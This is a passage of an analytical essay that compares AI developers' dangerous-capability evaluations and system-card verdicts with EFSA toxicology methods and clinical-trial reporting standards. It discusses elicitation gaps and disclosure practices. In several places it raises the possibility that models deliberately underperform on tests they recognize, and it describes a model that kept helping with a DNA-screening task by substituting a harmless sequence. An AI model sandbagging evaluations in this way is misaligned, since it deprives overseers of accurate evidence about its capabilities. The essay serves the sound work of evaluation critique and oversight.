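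In 2012, EPA still advised analysts to choose one plausible model that fits well. *Guidance on the use of the benchmark dose approach in risk assessment* (More, Bampidis and colleagues, 2022) instead tells EFSA's panels to average over a standard set of models. Each model gives a probability distribution for the benchmark dose and is weighted by how well the data support it. The BMDL is the dose for which the weighted average gives a 5% probability that the benchmark dose is lower. Suppose one model has a weight of 70% and gives a 2% probability that the benchmark dose is below some value, while another has a weight of 30% and gives 12%. The average is 0.7 × 2% + 0.3 × 12%, or 5%, so that value is the BMDL.

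Averaging across models prevents an analyst from picking the one with the most convenient answer, although somebody still has to choose the standard set of models. EFSA also calculates an upper limit, the BMDU, and uses its ratio to the lower limit, the BMDL, to show how precise the estimate is. If the data are very poor, the BMDL may be so far below the best estimate that More and colleagues question whether to use it.

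Regulators still use the older method despite its flaws. EFSA's *Scientific Opinion on waiving of the dog studies in the regulatory process* (July 2026) notes that they set most pesticide limits from a NOAEL, which EU rules require companies to report.

### From a list of doubts to a probability

A BMDL allows for the small number of animals and, with model averaging, for the choice of curve, but not for a badly run study or a type of harm that nobody looked for. *Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis in Scientific Assessments* (Benford, Halldorsson and colleagues, 2018) made EFSA's separate rules for such doubts compulsory in all its scientific assessments.

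The assessors first define the question precisely enough that a study could, in principle, settle it. They check each word and replace vague words such as "high" and words such as "safe" that contain a judgment about acceptable risk. OpenAI's phrase "many hardened real-world critical systems" would not pass this check. The assessors then list every source of uncertainty they find in the data and methods.

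Next, the assessors use probability to express the combined effect of as many of these uncertainties as possible. They use statistics where they have data and expert judgment where they don't. Because experts tend to be overconfident, EFSA has procedures, called expert knowledge elicitation, for questioning them. The organizers choose experts in the relevant fields, train them in judging probabilities, review the evidence with them, and record their reasons. EFSA publishes the experts' names and their judgments, but not who gave which judgment.

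Assessors can combine separate judgments by calculation. In an example from Benford and colleagues, experts think there is less than a 10% chance that a food contains more than 10 milligrams of a substance per kilogram, and less than a 5% chance that people eat more than 0.2 kilograms of the food a day. People can take in more than 2 milligrams of the substance a day only if at least one of those amounts is exceeded, so the chance that they do is less than 15%, the sum of the two percentages. This holds even if the two uncertainties are related.

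The same method works for an AI test. GPT-5.6 Sol's upper bound on Sandbox Bench was 20%, and the invented record of five retested models suggested adding 14 percentage points for hidden ability, which gives 34%. If experts accept a 5% chance that the bound is too low and a one-in-six chance that the allowance for hidden ability is too small, there is at most about a 22% chance that Sol's full success rate exceeds 34%.

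EFSA also has a scale that assigns probability ranges to words. "Likely" means 66% to 90%, and "extremely likely" means 95% to 99%. Assessors have to print the numbers beside the words. If they can't rule out any probability from 0% to 100%, they must report that the assessment is inconclusive.

Assessors must describe any uncertainties they can't include in a probability and state what they assumed about them, but they may not call them "minor" or "unlikely to matter". Benford and colleagues reason that anyone who can say that knows something about the size of the uncertainty and should include it in the probability. Under these rules, Anthropic could have written that Claude Mythos 5.1 fell short of a threshold "with some uncertainty" only if it added a number or said that it could not give one.

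Applying all of this to every product would take too long, so EFSA uses standard procedures for routine assessments. It checks in advance that the factors built into these procedures give enough protection against the usual uncertainties. Assessors then have to examine only what is unusual about the case, such as a study that departed from the test guidelines.

### Nine experts and a flame retardant

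EFSA applied these rules to the flame retardant 2,4,6-tribromophenol in *Update of the risk assessment of brominated phenols and their derivatives* (Knutsen, Åkesson and colleagues, 2024), which relied mainly on one 48-day rat study. The study's NOAEL was 300 milligrams per kilogram of body weight per day. For kidney damage, the benchmark dose was 694 and the BMDL was 353, and the panel used the BMDL.

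It then calculated the margin required between 353 milligrams and people's actual intake. It multiplied the usual factor of 100 by 6, because the rats had been exposed for only 48 days and people eat the chemical all their lives. It multiplied the result by 10 because nobody had tested for cancer or for damage to the nervous or immune system, among other harms. The required margin was therefore 6,000.

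The panel had 78,169 measurements of the chemical in food, but only 14 were high enough for laboratories to quantify. It made a low and a high estimate of intake. The low estimate counted every unquantified result as zero, and the high one assumed that many foods contained as much of the chemical as the laboratories could have missed. (OpenAI treats refusals similarly when it counts them first as failures and then as successes.) Among people who eat a lot of the relevant foods, the highest intake was 16 nanograms per kilogram of body weight a day on the low estimate and 2,400 on the high one, which gave margins of about 22 million and 145,000.

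Nine experts then estimated the probability that the chemical would prove to be a health concern at current intakes if better data resolved all the unusual uncertainties. Their first answers ranged from 1% to 25%. After discussion, they agreed on less than 5%, and the panel concluded "with at least 95% probability" that the chemical in people's diet is not a health concern. The experts thought the right margin might be anywhere from 1,000 to 100,000 instead of 6,000, but even 100,000 is less than 145,000.

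An initial answer of 25% is hard to reconcile with a consensus below 5%. The discussion may have corrected a misunderstanding, or the doubters may have given in to the majority. EFSA published the individual judgments in an annex, so readers can at least see that the experts disagreed.

The panel could also have chosen a stricter starting point, the BMDL of 116 for creatinine, a blood marker of kidney function. Using it would have reduced the smaller margin to about 48,000, still eight times the required 6,000, and the verdict is convincing mainly because the margin is so wide.

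When EFSA has less data, it reaches weaker conclusions or none. In the 2026 assessment, Knutsen and colleagues considered 27 flame retardants and could judge the risk from food for only three. For one of these, DBDPE, they gave a 66% to 90% probability that it is not a health concern. They gave no verdict on the other 24, rather than treating a lack of evidence as a sign of safety.

### Tokens as a dose

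In an AI test, the token budget can be compared to the dose, and each task to an animal. Testing a model at a single budget and seeing it fail every task is like running a toxicity study with one treated group and seeing no harm. The budget is then a kind of NOAEL, and it creates the same incentive to run small studies. A model with a true success rate of 5% has a 60% chance of failing all of ten tasks, but only a 5% chance of failing all of 60. A developer that wants to report no successes therefore does better with the smaller test, unless it must also report an upper bound on the success rate.

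A developer could instead estimate a benchmark budget, the number of tokens at which the model succeeds on 10% of tasks. Suppose the developer gives a model 20 tasks with 5 million tokens each, 20 others with 10 million and 20 others with 50 million, and the model solves none, one and four respectively. If the chance of success with $B$ million tokens is $1-e^{-qB}$, the best estimate of $q$ is 0.0042, which gives a benchmark budget of about 25 million tokens. The likelihood rule used for the dioxin data gives a lower limit of about 13 million. The developer would base its verdict on this lower limit, which a larger test would usually bring closer to the best estimate.

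Tool access is a cruder kind of dose. A developer can test a model without tools, then with a command line, then with internet access as well. These levels are ordered, but the distance between them can't be measured, so the developer can't fit a curve to estimate results between levels. The developer can only report the highest level at which the model failed the task, and that figure has all the weaknesses of a NOAEL.

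Even with tokens, the comparison with food fails once the limit is known, because a regulator can ban a chemical or restrict how much of it food may contain, whereas an attacker chooses the token budget. At the prices AISI paid, 13 million tokens cost less than $3. A developer can limit how much each customer uses, but not how much somebody who has stolen the model's weights uses.

Toxicologists give rats far more of a chemical than people will ever eat, which makes harm visible in a small group, and then estimate the risk at lower doses. The BMDL for tribromophenol was 145,000 times the highest estimate of what people eat. AI developers often test with less computing power than a serious attacker could buy, so they have to extrapolate upward, beyond the range of their data. To match the toxicologists' factor of 100 for an attacker who can spend $1,000 per attempt, a developer would have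 to spend $100,000 per attempt in the test.

Tasks also differ from laboratory rats, which breeders keep as alike as they can and researchers assign to doses at random. Hand-picked tasks vary greatly in difficulty, so the curve may be a poor guide to the tasks an attacker has in mind.

### What the factors rest on

An allowance for poor elicitation serves the same purpose as an assessment factor. A developer can divide a benchmark budget by it instead of adding it to a score. If a skilled attacker's software lets a model do the same work with a fifth of the tokens, the developer divides by five, and a lower limit of 13 million tokens becomes 2.6 million.

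The five is hard to justify. Toxicologists can compare animals and people for many chemicals, and the differences between rats and humans have not changed since 1984. AI developers have only scattered before-and-after results, such as GPT-4 Turbo's gains from a better scaffold, and people tend to publish them because they are striking. The size of the gap may also change with each generation of models, so even a good record could soon be out of date.

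Toxicology has no factor for deception either. Unlike a chemical, an AI model may recognize that it is being tested and underperform. Attackers also look for whatever the testers missed.

Anthropic's original sixfold buffer was in effect an assessment factor, which the company dropped because it could not justify the factor's size. Regulators kept using the factor of 100 as a rough number for years while toxicologists collected the comparisons that would support or correct it. A developer could do the same by adopting a provisional factor, labeling it as a guess, and revising it based on retests of older models.

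An AI developer could not yet use that factor the way EFSA uses its standard ones, to avoid examining the usual uncertainties again in every case. Benford and colleagues allow this only after assessors have worked out how likely the whole procedure is to give the intended protection. The developer would have to apply the procedure to many older models whose abilities are now better known, and count how often it would have cleared a model that was over the threshold. The tests would also have to stay the same long enough for the count to be informative, and so far developers have replaced them every few months.

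## What AI developers disclose, compared with trials and toxicology

EFSA's opinions include the factors it applied and the experts' individual judgments, so a reader can redo most of the calculation. A reader can do the same for an AI model only if the developer publishes the numbers behind its verdict. McCaslin and colleagues, who include staff of METR and SecureBio, wrote a checklist of what developers should publish, called the Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports (STREAM). They cited CONSORT as an example of a standard that had helped an older field.

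The first version of STREAM has 28 criteria and covers only sets of test questions and tasks in chemistry and biology. It leaves out uplift trials and red-teaming, in which experts try to get dangerous help from a model. Under STREAM, a developer should explain which threat a test relates to, how many questions it has and who graded the answers. The developer should also report the exact model version, the safeguards in use, the number of runs, a measure of uncertainty and a comparison with human experts. The last group of criteria concerns the conclusions drawn from the results, including how long the developer had to interpret them before release and whether anybody disagreed with the interpretation.

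Like CONSORT, STREAM covers only reporting quality. A developer that fully described a test of five easy questions would score well.

### Three reports from spring 2025

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the STREAM checklist to OpenAI's report on o3, Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers chose these reports because they were among the most detailed at the time, so the results probably overstate how much the industry discloses. All three researchers had helped to write STREAM, and they acknowledge that reasonable people could score some items differently. For most tests, two of them scored the report separately, and then the group settled any differences. They sent the results to the companies for comment.

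OpenAI met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria at least partly for ProtocolQA, a test about laboratory procedures, but only 8 of 22 for a set of long questions about biological risk. Anthropic met at most 11 of 23 on any test, and Google DeepMind at most 5 of 19. In the overall tally, 16 of the 23 criteria were at least partly met in at least one of the three reports, so the developers could have closed much of the gap by adopting one another's reporting practices.

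Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all used versions of SecureBio's virology test. Google DeepMind gave confidence intervals for its results but no human scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave human scores but no labeled intervals. Readers need both to tell whether a model is better than the experts or scored higher by chance.

Reed and colleagues added the missing human scores to Google DeepMind's graph. Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. The virology comparison is unfair to the experts, though, because they had to pick every correct answer to a question while the model had to pick only one, according to a note under the graph.

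The same difference in format hid an improvement in OpenAI's models. On the version with one correct answer, o3 and the older o1 both scored 59%. When SecureBio later gave them the harder version, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. If both models answered all 322 questions, the 95% interval for the nine-point gap is about 1.5 to 16.5 points, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. The easier version may have been close to saturated.

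Anthropic used a private test of 33 questions on biological weapons. On a test that short, a score near 50% has a margin of error of about 17 percentage points. Without a sample question, outsiders couldn't tell whether the test measured recall of facts or the ability to plan.

No report met the other seven criteria. Reed and colleagues particularly noted that no developer gave an example question, fully described its elicitation, or said what results would have falsified its conclusion.

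The missing falsification conditions matter most for a threshold verdict. If a developer concludes that its model is below a threshold, readers need to know which results would have led it to conclude the opposite. Otherwise they can't tell whether the tests could have changed the verdict. In a non-inferiority trial, the margin sets this condition. Reed and colleagues suggest that developers publish in advance an indicative set of results that would point to a higher risk than expected. They don't ask for a binding rule, since the science is immature and the best interpretation may change.

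The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared seven developers on elicitation and found that three had reported no tests. One of the others counted a hacking task as solved if any of 12 attempts succeeded, often allowed a single attempt on self-improvement tasks, and scored the most common of 32 answers to each multiple-choice question about biological risk. Each method may suit its test, but the three scores measure different quantities and are not directly comparable.

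Developers have since disclosed more on two of these three points. OpenAI kept its indicator thresholds largely internal in 2025, but published them beside many of the scores in its card for GPT-6 Astra. It also says there that laboratory uplift studies could still change the High verdict in biology. This is a falsification condition, but it covers only evidence that would lower the assessed risk. Reed and colleagues consider it especially important to state what evidence would raise it.

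Anthropic now gives more detail about elicitation. In its system card for Claude Opus 5, it reports that the model had two hours of tool use, a graphics processor and one million tokens for each attempt at the RNA design task. For the test of predicting which AAV shells will package DNA, the model had 24 hours and two million tokens, with no internet access. Anthropic ran that test under five conditions, with eight attempts at each, to see how much outside models and training data helped.

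These details let readers criticize the tests. Two million tokens cost well under a dollar at the prices the AI Security Institute (AISI) paid, while the threat in Anthropic's policy is a team with millions of dollars. The limit on the RNA task makes sense for comparing the model with people, who had two to three hours, but is less suitable for estimating the most the model can do.

### How Anthropic cleared Claude Opus 5

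Anthropic expresses no uncertainty in its conclusion about CB-2, its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons: "We have determined that Claude Opus 5 does not cross the CB-2 threshold." The evidence for this conclusion is much less clear-cut.

Anthropic ran two automated tests related to this threshold, the RNA task and the AAV task, and set a score for each that it would consider notable. Opus 5 exceeded both scores. On the AAV task, this meant that its predictions, made from its own knowledge, were better than those from a simple use of an existing protein model. Anthropic calls both skills "necessary but insufficient" for designing dangerous sequences, so these are rule-out tests. Because Opus 5 passed them, they can't support the verdict that it is below the threshold.

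Anthropic relied instead on a comparison with Claude Mythos 5, a model it had already cleared. Its main evidence was the three 24-hour protein-design campaigns, in which only Mythos 5 delivered all its designs. In one run, Opus 5 gave up trying to make the proteins avoid binding a nearly identical protein related to the target. In the other, it produced no output for the last eight hours.

A better-supported result supports the same conclusion. Anthropic gave each model eight graded reports from earlier attempts at the RNA task and told it to improve on them. Over eight attempts, Opus 5 did slightly worse than Mythos 5 on all but one measure. This suggests that Mythos 5 is somewhat better at learning from earlier work, which a long research project requires. The result doesn't show how far either model is from the threshold.

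The campaigns also tested the model working alone, whereas Anthropic's threshold concerns what a well-resourced team could do with it. Opus 5 failed because it kept checking its own work, and a biologist working with it would have noticed long before eight hours had passed and told it to move on. Anthropic itself warns that getting the most scientific help out of a model is "a challenging and error-prone process even for expert researchers". This is a reason to expect a large elicitation gap, and so to be cautious about concluding that a model is below the threshold because it got stuck.

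Anthropic's reasoning is also somewhat circular. It ran only automated tests, without expert red-teaming or uplift trials, on the ground that Opus 5 doesn't push the frontier beyond Mythos 5. But whether Opus 5 does so in biology was one of the questions the tests had to answer. The omitted studies involve people working with the model, so they would have resembled the threat more closely. They are also slow and expensive, and it would be unreasonable to demand them for every release. When a model matches the previous best on automated tests, though, there is a strong case for running at least a small study of this kind.

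Judging a model by comparison with an earlier one also carries over any error in the earlier verdict. Suppose Anthropic is 90% sure that Mythos 5 is below the threshold and 90% sure that Opus 5 is no more capable. Under the rule EFSA uses to combine separate judgments, the chance that Opus 5 is over the threshold could be as high as 20%. Clearing a third model by comparison with Opus 5 would raise that upper bound again. Toxicologists avoid this by returning to the original study for each assessment, and Anthropic could do the same by retesting Mythos 5 each time.

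Anthropic's judgment about automated AI research depends even less on published numbers. The company considers its staff's impressions of the model and tracks how much AI speeds up its work, but it publishes little of this tracking data, citing competition. Outsiders therefore have to trust the company on the measures that bear most directly on the threshold.

The results it does publish would be more useful with intervals. A research task on forecasting has a threshold of 5.3 for the model's error, where lower is better. Mythos 5 beat it with 4.51, and Opus 5 missed it with 5.68. Anthropic's table gives single numbers, so a reader can't tell whether Opus 5 is worse at forecasting or had a bad run. (Anthropic no longer uses these tasks to decide the verdict.)

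Graphs can also omit weak runs. In one graph of the RNA results, Anthropic leaves out the points for runs that did worse than the median human. It discloses this in the caption, and the graph still shows each model's average, but a reader judging how often a model fails would want to see those points.

### The verdicts of OpenAI and Google

OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on November 17. According to Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), the company "determined" that both GPT-6.2 models meet the Critical threshold in cybersecurity and the High threshold in biology and chemistry. It determined that Astra also meets the High threshold for AI self-improvement but Sol does not. In September, OpenAI used a softer verb for the earlier GPT-6 Astra, writing "We now believe Astra meets the Critical cybersecurity capability threshold".

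Most of these verdicts are that a model has a capability, which is easier to show than that Sol is below the High threshold for self-improvement or that Astra is below Critical in biology. The summary Mowshowitz quotes doesn't state the conclusion about Astra. Readers have to infer it from the word "High", and can't tell from the summary whether OpenAI ruled out the Critical capability or merely failed to find it.

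In the GPT-6.2 card, OpenAI separates the tests it used to assess each threshold from "additional informational assessments". This resembles the distinction between primary and secondary outcomes in a trial, and it makes an unwelcome result harder to hide among dozens of others. The separation would be more convincing if OpenAI registered it before testing, because readers of the finished card can't rule out that OpenAI labeled a test informational after running it.

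OpenAI also labels some tests as exploratory. In one, the model predicts whether an experiment will support a hypothesis. Turner quotes OpenAI as saying that the test uses 21 unpublished results from seven academics. Even if all 21 are independent, a success rate of about half would be uncertain by 21 percentage points either way, so OpenAI is right to call the test exploratory.

OpenAI gives 95% intervals for its jailbreak tests, so it could calculate them for threshold tests too. An interval can't be calculated from a percentage alone, but OpenAI printed the counts for Sandbox Bench, so readers can calculate that one themselves.

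Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) states that the company "cannot rule out" two critical capability levels and excludes others "with reasonable confidence". The two phrases express different degrees of certainty and need very different support. One impressive result is enough to justify "cannot rule out". A perfect score like Argon's 12 of 12 simulated attacks, for example, would make it impossible to rule out the ability to carry out attacks of that kind.

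To rule out a level, Google has to show that the model failed because it lacks the ability. Its report has separate sections on elicitation and outside testing, and the chapter on weapons also considers whether the model deliberately underperformed. Deliberate underperformance matters mainly when ruling out a level, because a model can fake a failure more easily than a success.

On automated research, Google bases its case on finding "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" in its own work, and on finding that people remain involved although AI is automating some parts. Like Anthropic's reports from staff, this is evidence of how much the company has gained from its models so far. It measures the real activity rather than a proxy, but it can lag behind the models' ability because researchers need time to learn how to use a new model.

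For cyberattacks, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report*, on an earlier model, says the company studied several high-impact attacks with experts, who estimated the cost of each step and how much a more capable AI could reduce it. Ruling out a risk threshold on this basis is only as reliable as those estimates. If the experts' estimates for the most expensive step differed by a factor of three, the range of plausible savings would also be wide, and readers would need to see it.

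"Reasonable confidence" could mean anything from 70% to 99%, but readers can see from the contrast between the two phrases which verdicts Google is less sure of. In April 2026, Google DeepMind also added tracked capability levels, a lower tier that lets it report that a model is approaching a critical level.

### The practices side by side

The table gives examples of what each developer has published, and a developer that doesn't follow a practice in one report may follow it in another. The last two columns describe what trial researchers and EFSA's assessors are supposed to do, though trial researchers in particular often don't do it.

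| Practice | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | Clinical trial report | EFSA opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prespecified rule | Indicator thresholds for many tests, then judgment | "Notable" scores for each test, then judgment | Critical and tracked levels, then judgment | Primary outcome, analysis plan and margin | Precisely defined question, standard factors |
| Sample size | 22 challenges, 156 questions | Eight attempts per design task, "multiple" snapshots | 12 simulated attacks | Number per group, with reasons | Number of measurements, such as 78,169 for one chemical |
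| Interval | For jailbreak tests | For the capability index | For the virology test in 2025 | For the main result | Lower and upper limits of the benchmark dose |
| Elicitation statement | Helpful-only versions; results are "a lower bound" | Helpful-only version, time and token limits | Separate sections on elicitation | Exact treatments compared | Doses and length of study |
| Failed or missing runs | Refusals scored both ways on knowledge tests | Highest score across snapshots; weak runs missing from one graph | Section on deliberate underperformance | Rule for people who stop or switch treatment | Unquantified results counted low and high |
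| Stated confidence | "We now believe" | "With some uncertainty" (Mythos 5.1) | "With reasonable confidence" | 95% interval | Probability, such as "at least 95%" |
| Outside review | SecureBio, Irregular, AISI, Apollo Research | AISI; Dyno Therapeutics graded the RNA task | Outside testing in several risk areas | Data monitoring committee | Expert panel, with individual judgments in an annex |

AI developers come closest to the older fields on sample size. This is a useful start because readers can calculate the missing intervals from the counts, as long as related tasks are identified. Developers differ most from those fields in the first row. Trial researchers also use judgment, but mostly to choose the margin. Once the results are in, the margin and the interval largely determine the verdict. AI developers set thresholds for single tests and then use judgment again to combine the results,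 so a reader who knows every score still can't derive the verdict.

A single rule may be too much to expect when tests become obsolete within months. EFSA offers a more realistic model. Its experts also use judgment to combine very different kinds of evidence, but they have to state the result as a probability and give their reasons. Readers can later check how often the experts were right, which they cannot do with a phrase like "with some uncertainty".

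### What outside evaluators add

The table counts very different kinds of outside review as the same. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI commissioned or received evaluations of alignment from AISI and from Apollo Research, a safety lab. These evaluations measure how the model tends to behave, so they provide little evidence about whether it can build a weapon. Irregular tested what the model can do, and without those tests, readers would not have known how much OpenAI's cybersecurity verdict depends on the definition of "hardened".

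SecureBio's work on GPT-6.2 Astra shows how much an evaluator can do in 18 days. SecureBio received access on October 26 and delivered its first findings four days later. It got updated versions on November 6 and finished its report on November 13, and OpenAI released the model on November 17. SecureBio chose its own methods, although OpenAI suggested ways to bring out the model's full ability. SecureBio also reviewed its assessment against AEF-1, a standard for independent testing.

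Its most important finding was the model's lack of refusals on the DNA-screening test, which OpenAI then corrected. Before the correction, the model sometimes swapped the dangerous sequence for a harmless one and kept helping, so a user could apply the same method to the original sequence. With all its safeguards on, the model had refused throughout, but filters can fail, and OpenAI switches them off for some trusted customers.

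SecureBio's capability results are more reassuring but less certain. It found "mixed changes relative to earlier models rather than a distinct step change". On the virology test, GPT-6.2 Astra scored about three points higher than GPT-6 Astra. This is weak evidence of improvement, because the four versions of GPT-6.2 Astra that SecureBio tested varied by about as much. Their scores ranged from about 59% to 62%, although they differed only in their safeguards. SecureBio ran the questions at least ten times, which removes most of the run-to-run variance but not the differences caused by which questions each version refused.

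GPT-6.2 Astra also scored lower than its predecessor on a molecular biology test and on a test of highly specialized knowledge. Its scores on OpenAI's own High-level biology tests fell slightly too. Mowshowitz worries that the model may be underperforming on purpose, because OpenAI found more signs of test recognition in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. A fault in either team's setup is a less likely explanation because both teams saw some scores fall. Deliberate underperformance remains possible, since a model could recognize both teams' tests. Both teams could investigate this by reporting scores separately for runs in which the model mentions being tested.

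Outside evaluators depend on the developer in ways that a drug regulator doesn't. The developer decides which versions of a model they see, and when. SecureBio did not issue a verdict on OpenAI's thresholds, so the decision remained with OpenAI, whose own product was awaiting release. SecureBio published its summary on December 2, 15 days after the release, and AISI published its Zero Energy results on cybersecurity two weeks after the same release. Reports published this late can correct a mistaken verdict, but only after people have begun using the model.

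### Criticism and the developers' replies

Some critics object to what developers leave out. In 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro before publishing any account of its safety tests, and experts accused it of breaking promises it had made to the US government and at international meetings. Fortune reported that Google called this accusation "inaccurate" and said a fuller technical report would follow once the model was fully available. On that timetable, outsiders would get the evidence long after the decision it was supposed to inform. Google then published a six-page model card, which at least one expert called "meager" on safety testing.

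Others ask whether the tests could support the verdict even if developers published everything. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards, it explained that "clearly ruling out ASL-3 risks is not possible". "ASL-3 risks" was its term at the time for the risks that required those safeguards. Ho and Berg, in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, asked how the company had reached that conclusion, and whether such tests measure an amateur's chance of making a biological weapon at all. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues later gave their question more force, because AI helped novices much less with real experiments than with written problems.

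McCaslin and colleagues are mainly concerned about credibility. They point out that companies in other industries have used selective evidence to defend dangerous products. Volkswagen manipulated emissions tests, and the drug company Merck obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years. They don't accuse AI developers of anything similar, but they argue that readers who see only a company's conclusions can't tell an honest company from a dishonest one. This argument holds even though METR and SecureBio, two of the organizations behind STREAM, test AI models themselves and so might gain from demands for outside review.

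Developers can reply that full disclosure would help attackers. OpenAI asked two leading experts in pandemic science to test whether a version of GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards would reveal sensitive information about biological threats. It withheld their findings because publication "could itself pose a safety risk", according to Turner, and published only their overall judgment that the model "shows weakness" at thinking up new threats. This is a good reason for secrecy, but it leaves readers no way to assess the two experts' judgment.

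For such cases, McCaslin and colleagues recommend giving the sensitive details to an independent body, such as a government institute, and publishing a statement from it. The body could confirm, for instance, that the experts had enough time and that their notes support the conclusion. Developers can also publish a test question with the name of the pathogen removed. Much of what is missing from system cards would be of no use to an attacker, including confidence intervals, the number of failed runs, and the score that would have changed the verdict. Details of elicitation are harder to publish, because a prompt that brings out a dangerous ability in a test may do the same for a criminal. Reed and colleagues add that competitors might want the prompt too.

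Time is another constraint. Developers write system cards under commercial pressure, often with several teams working in parallel, and an outside evaluator may have less than three weeks. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge this and supply a three-page template to make reporting faster. Some of the missing items would take minutes to add, such as the number of questions in a test, which can be copied from the paper that introduced it. Others, such as a larger human baseline or a second uplift trial, would take months. A developer can't produce those between the end of training and the release date, but it sets that date itself, and it can prepare them while the model is still in training, as trial researchers write analysis plans before data arrive.

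Anthropic argues in the Opus 5 card that if the safeguards for a threshold are already in place, deciding exactly whether a model has crossed it is "less consequential", so the company may discuss the question in less detail. This argument is a sound defense of its verdict on known biological weapons, because Anthropic treats Opus 5 as having that capability and a narrower interval wouldn't change what the company does. The money might be better spent on testing the safeguards, since SecureBio found a weakness in those of OpenAI's model within days.

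A measurement can matter even when it doesn't change today's safeguards. No safeguard works every time, so the remaining risk depends on how much a model could help someone who gets past it. Anthropic also needs to know how much the model could help before it loosens a safeguard, as it did with Fable 5's biology blocks in August.

The argument doesn't apply when a developer declares that a threshold has not been crossed, because the verdict then determines whether stricter protections are needed. Anthropic concluded that Opus 5 had not crossed its thresholds for novel weapons and automated research. Precision matters most for such verdicts, and Anthropic relied on three protein-design runs, a comparison with another model, and the impressions of its own staff.

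## Deciding on a verdict and writing it down

How sure Anthropic needed to be about Opus 5 depends on what a wrong verdict would cost. Let $C_F$ be the cost of a false alarm and $C_M$ the cost of a missed crossing. If the model has crossed the threshold with probability $p$, a developer that applies the safeguards can expect to lose $(1-p)C_F$, and one that doesn't can expect to lose $pC_M$. The safeguards are worth applying when the second loss is larger, which happens when

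$$p>\frac{C_F}{C_F+C_M}.$$

If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the cutoff is 1/21, or 4.8%. If it is 100 times as bad, the cutoff is about 1%.

$C_M$ should include only the harm that the safeguards would have prevented, minus the burden they would have imposed. If the safeguards would prevent only half as much harm, a ratio of 20 becomes roughly 10, and the cutoff rises to about 9%. A developer with weak safeguards therefore has less reason to apply them on thin evidence, but more reason to improve them or hold the model back.

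Nobody knows the ratio precisely, and a developer that counts only its own losses will set it too low, because outsiders bear most of the harm from a miss. Each safeguard also has its own cutoff. Extra monitoring might do a hundredth as much harm as a miss, so it would be worth starting at a probability of 1%. A long pause in development might do a quarter as much harm, so it would be worth it only above 20%. OpenAI did roughly this in August, when it restricted and monitored Astra before deciding whether the model was Critical.

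### Two burdens of proof

A developer can apply safeguards unless its tests rule the capability out, or apply them only if its tests rule the capability in. Each policy implies a judgment about how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. Suppose the developer uses a 95% standard and had no strong opinion before testing. Under the first policy, it applies safeguards whenever the probability that the model has crossed the threshold is above about 5%, as if a miss were 19 times as bad as a false alarm. Under the second, it waits until the probability is above 95%, as if a false alarm were 19 times as bad as a miss. Few people would defend that second ratio for biological weapons.

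The choice of policy matters a lot in the invented evaluation with 24 tasks and a standard error of 0.084. Suppose the indicator threshold is 0.70 and a model's true success rate is 0.80. The first policy would almost never clear this model, but the second would leave it without safeguards about two thirds of the time. For a harmless model with a true rate of 0.60, the first policy would apply needless safeguards about two thirds of the time, and the second almost never would. With 100 tasks, both of the two-thirds error rates fall to about one fifth.

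The first policy also rewards larger tests, while the second rewards small ones, which is the incentive Crump complained about in toxicology.

From October 2024, Anthropic's policy required an affirmative case that a model was "sufficiently far" from a threshold. The October 2024 policy also let Anthropic rule out the threshold for automated AI research by showing that the model had not reached an easier checkpoint. The distance between the checkpoint and the threshold works as a safety margin that a developer doesn't have to express as a number.

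### Precaution enters practice

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards without having decided whether the model needed them. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) gives the reasons. Opus 4 did clearly better than its predecessor on some weapons-related tests, and some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tested before. Anthropic also noted that the closer a model is to a threshold, the longer it takes to determine whether the model has crossed it.

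Before it had the results, the company had decided to use the safeguards on its next top model, partly to practice using them before they became necessary. The safeguards included filters that check what users ask and what the model answers, and more than 100 security controls. One of these controls limits how fast data can leave the company's systems, so that a thief would need a long time to copy the model's weights.

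Readers could still learn something from Anthropic's precaution, because Anthropic did not apply it to Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model that it tested at about the same time. Sonnet 4 improved only modestly and did not approach the threshold.

OpenAI followed in July, treating a model that could browse the web and use a computer as High in biology (*ChatGPT Agent System Card*, 2025). It said it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. But it argued that earlier models were already "on the cusp" of High, and that several small improvements could together carry a model across the threshold even if none looked important alone.

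The test results were mixed. The agent did no better than earlier models on virology troubleshooting. On ten very hard biology questions that required searching the literature, it answered four correctly, while the older o3 averaged 1.5. But SecureBio had chosen questions that o3 usually got wrong, so o3 was bound to do badly. The exact 95% interval for four out of ten is also wide, from 12% to 74%. Seven experts who spent a few hours with the agent thought it could help trained researchers a great deal, but they also found errors that could set a semi-experienced person back by months.

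This evidence could not have shown that the model had the capability, and OpenAI was right not to wait for evidence that could. Boaz Barak of OpenAI, quoted by Fortune (2025), said it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release the model without comprehensive safeguards. By the cost rule, he was right if there was even a modest chance that the model could help a novice.

### When "not ruled out" becomes a formula

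A precaution is less informative when a developer repeats it for every model. In its GPT-5 system card, OpenAI used almost the same sentence about lacking definitive evidence as it had for ChatGPT Agent. A year later, in the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI was "treating" three models as High in biology and cybersecurity, including Luna, the fastest and cheapest. This wording doesn't show whether OpenAI thought the chance that a model had actually crossed the threshold was 10% or 90%, or whether its estimate had changed.

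The wording can confuse even interested readers. In *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, an online forum discussion, one participant was unsure how a model that has reached a level differs from one that its developer treats as if it had. Users get the same safeguards either way, but the two verdicts mean very different things to governments and competitors, because only the first is a claim that the danger exists.

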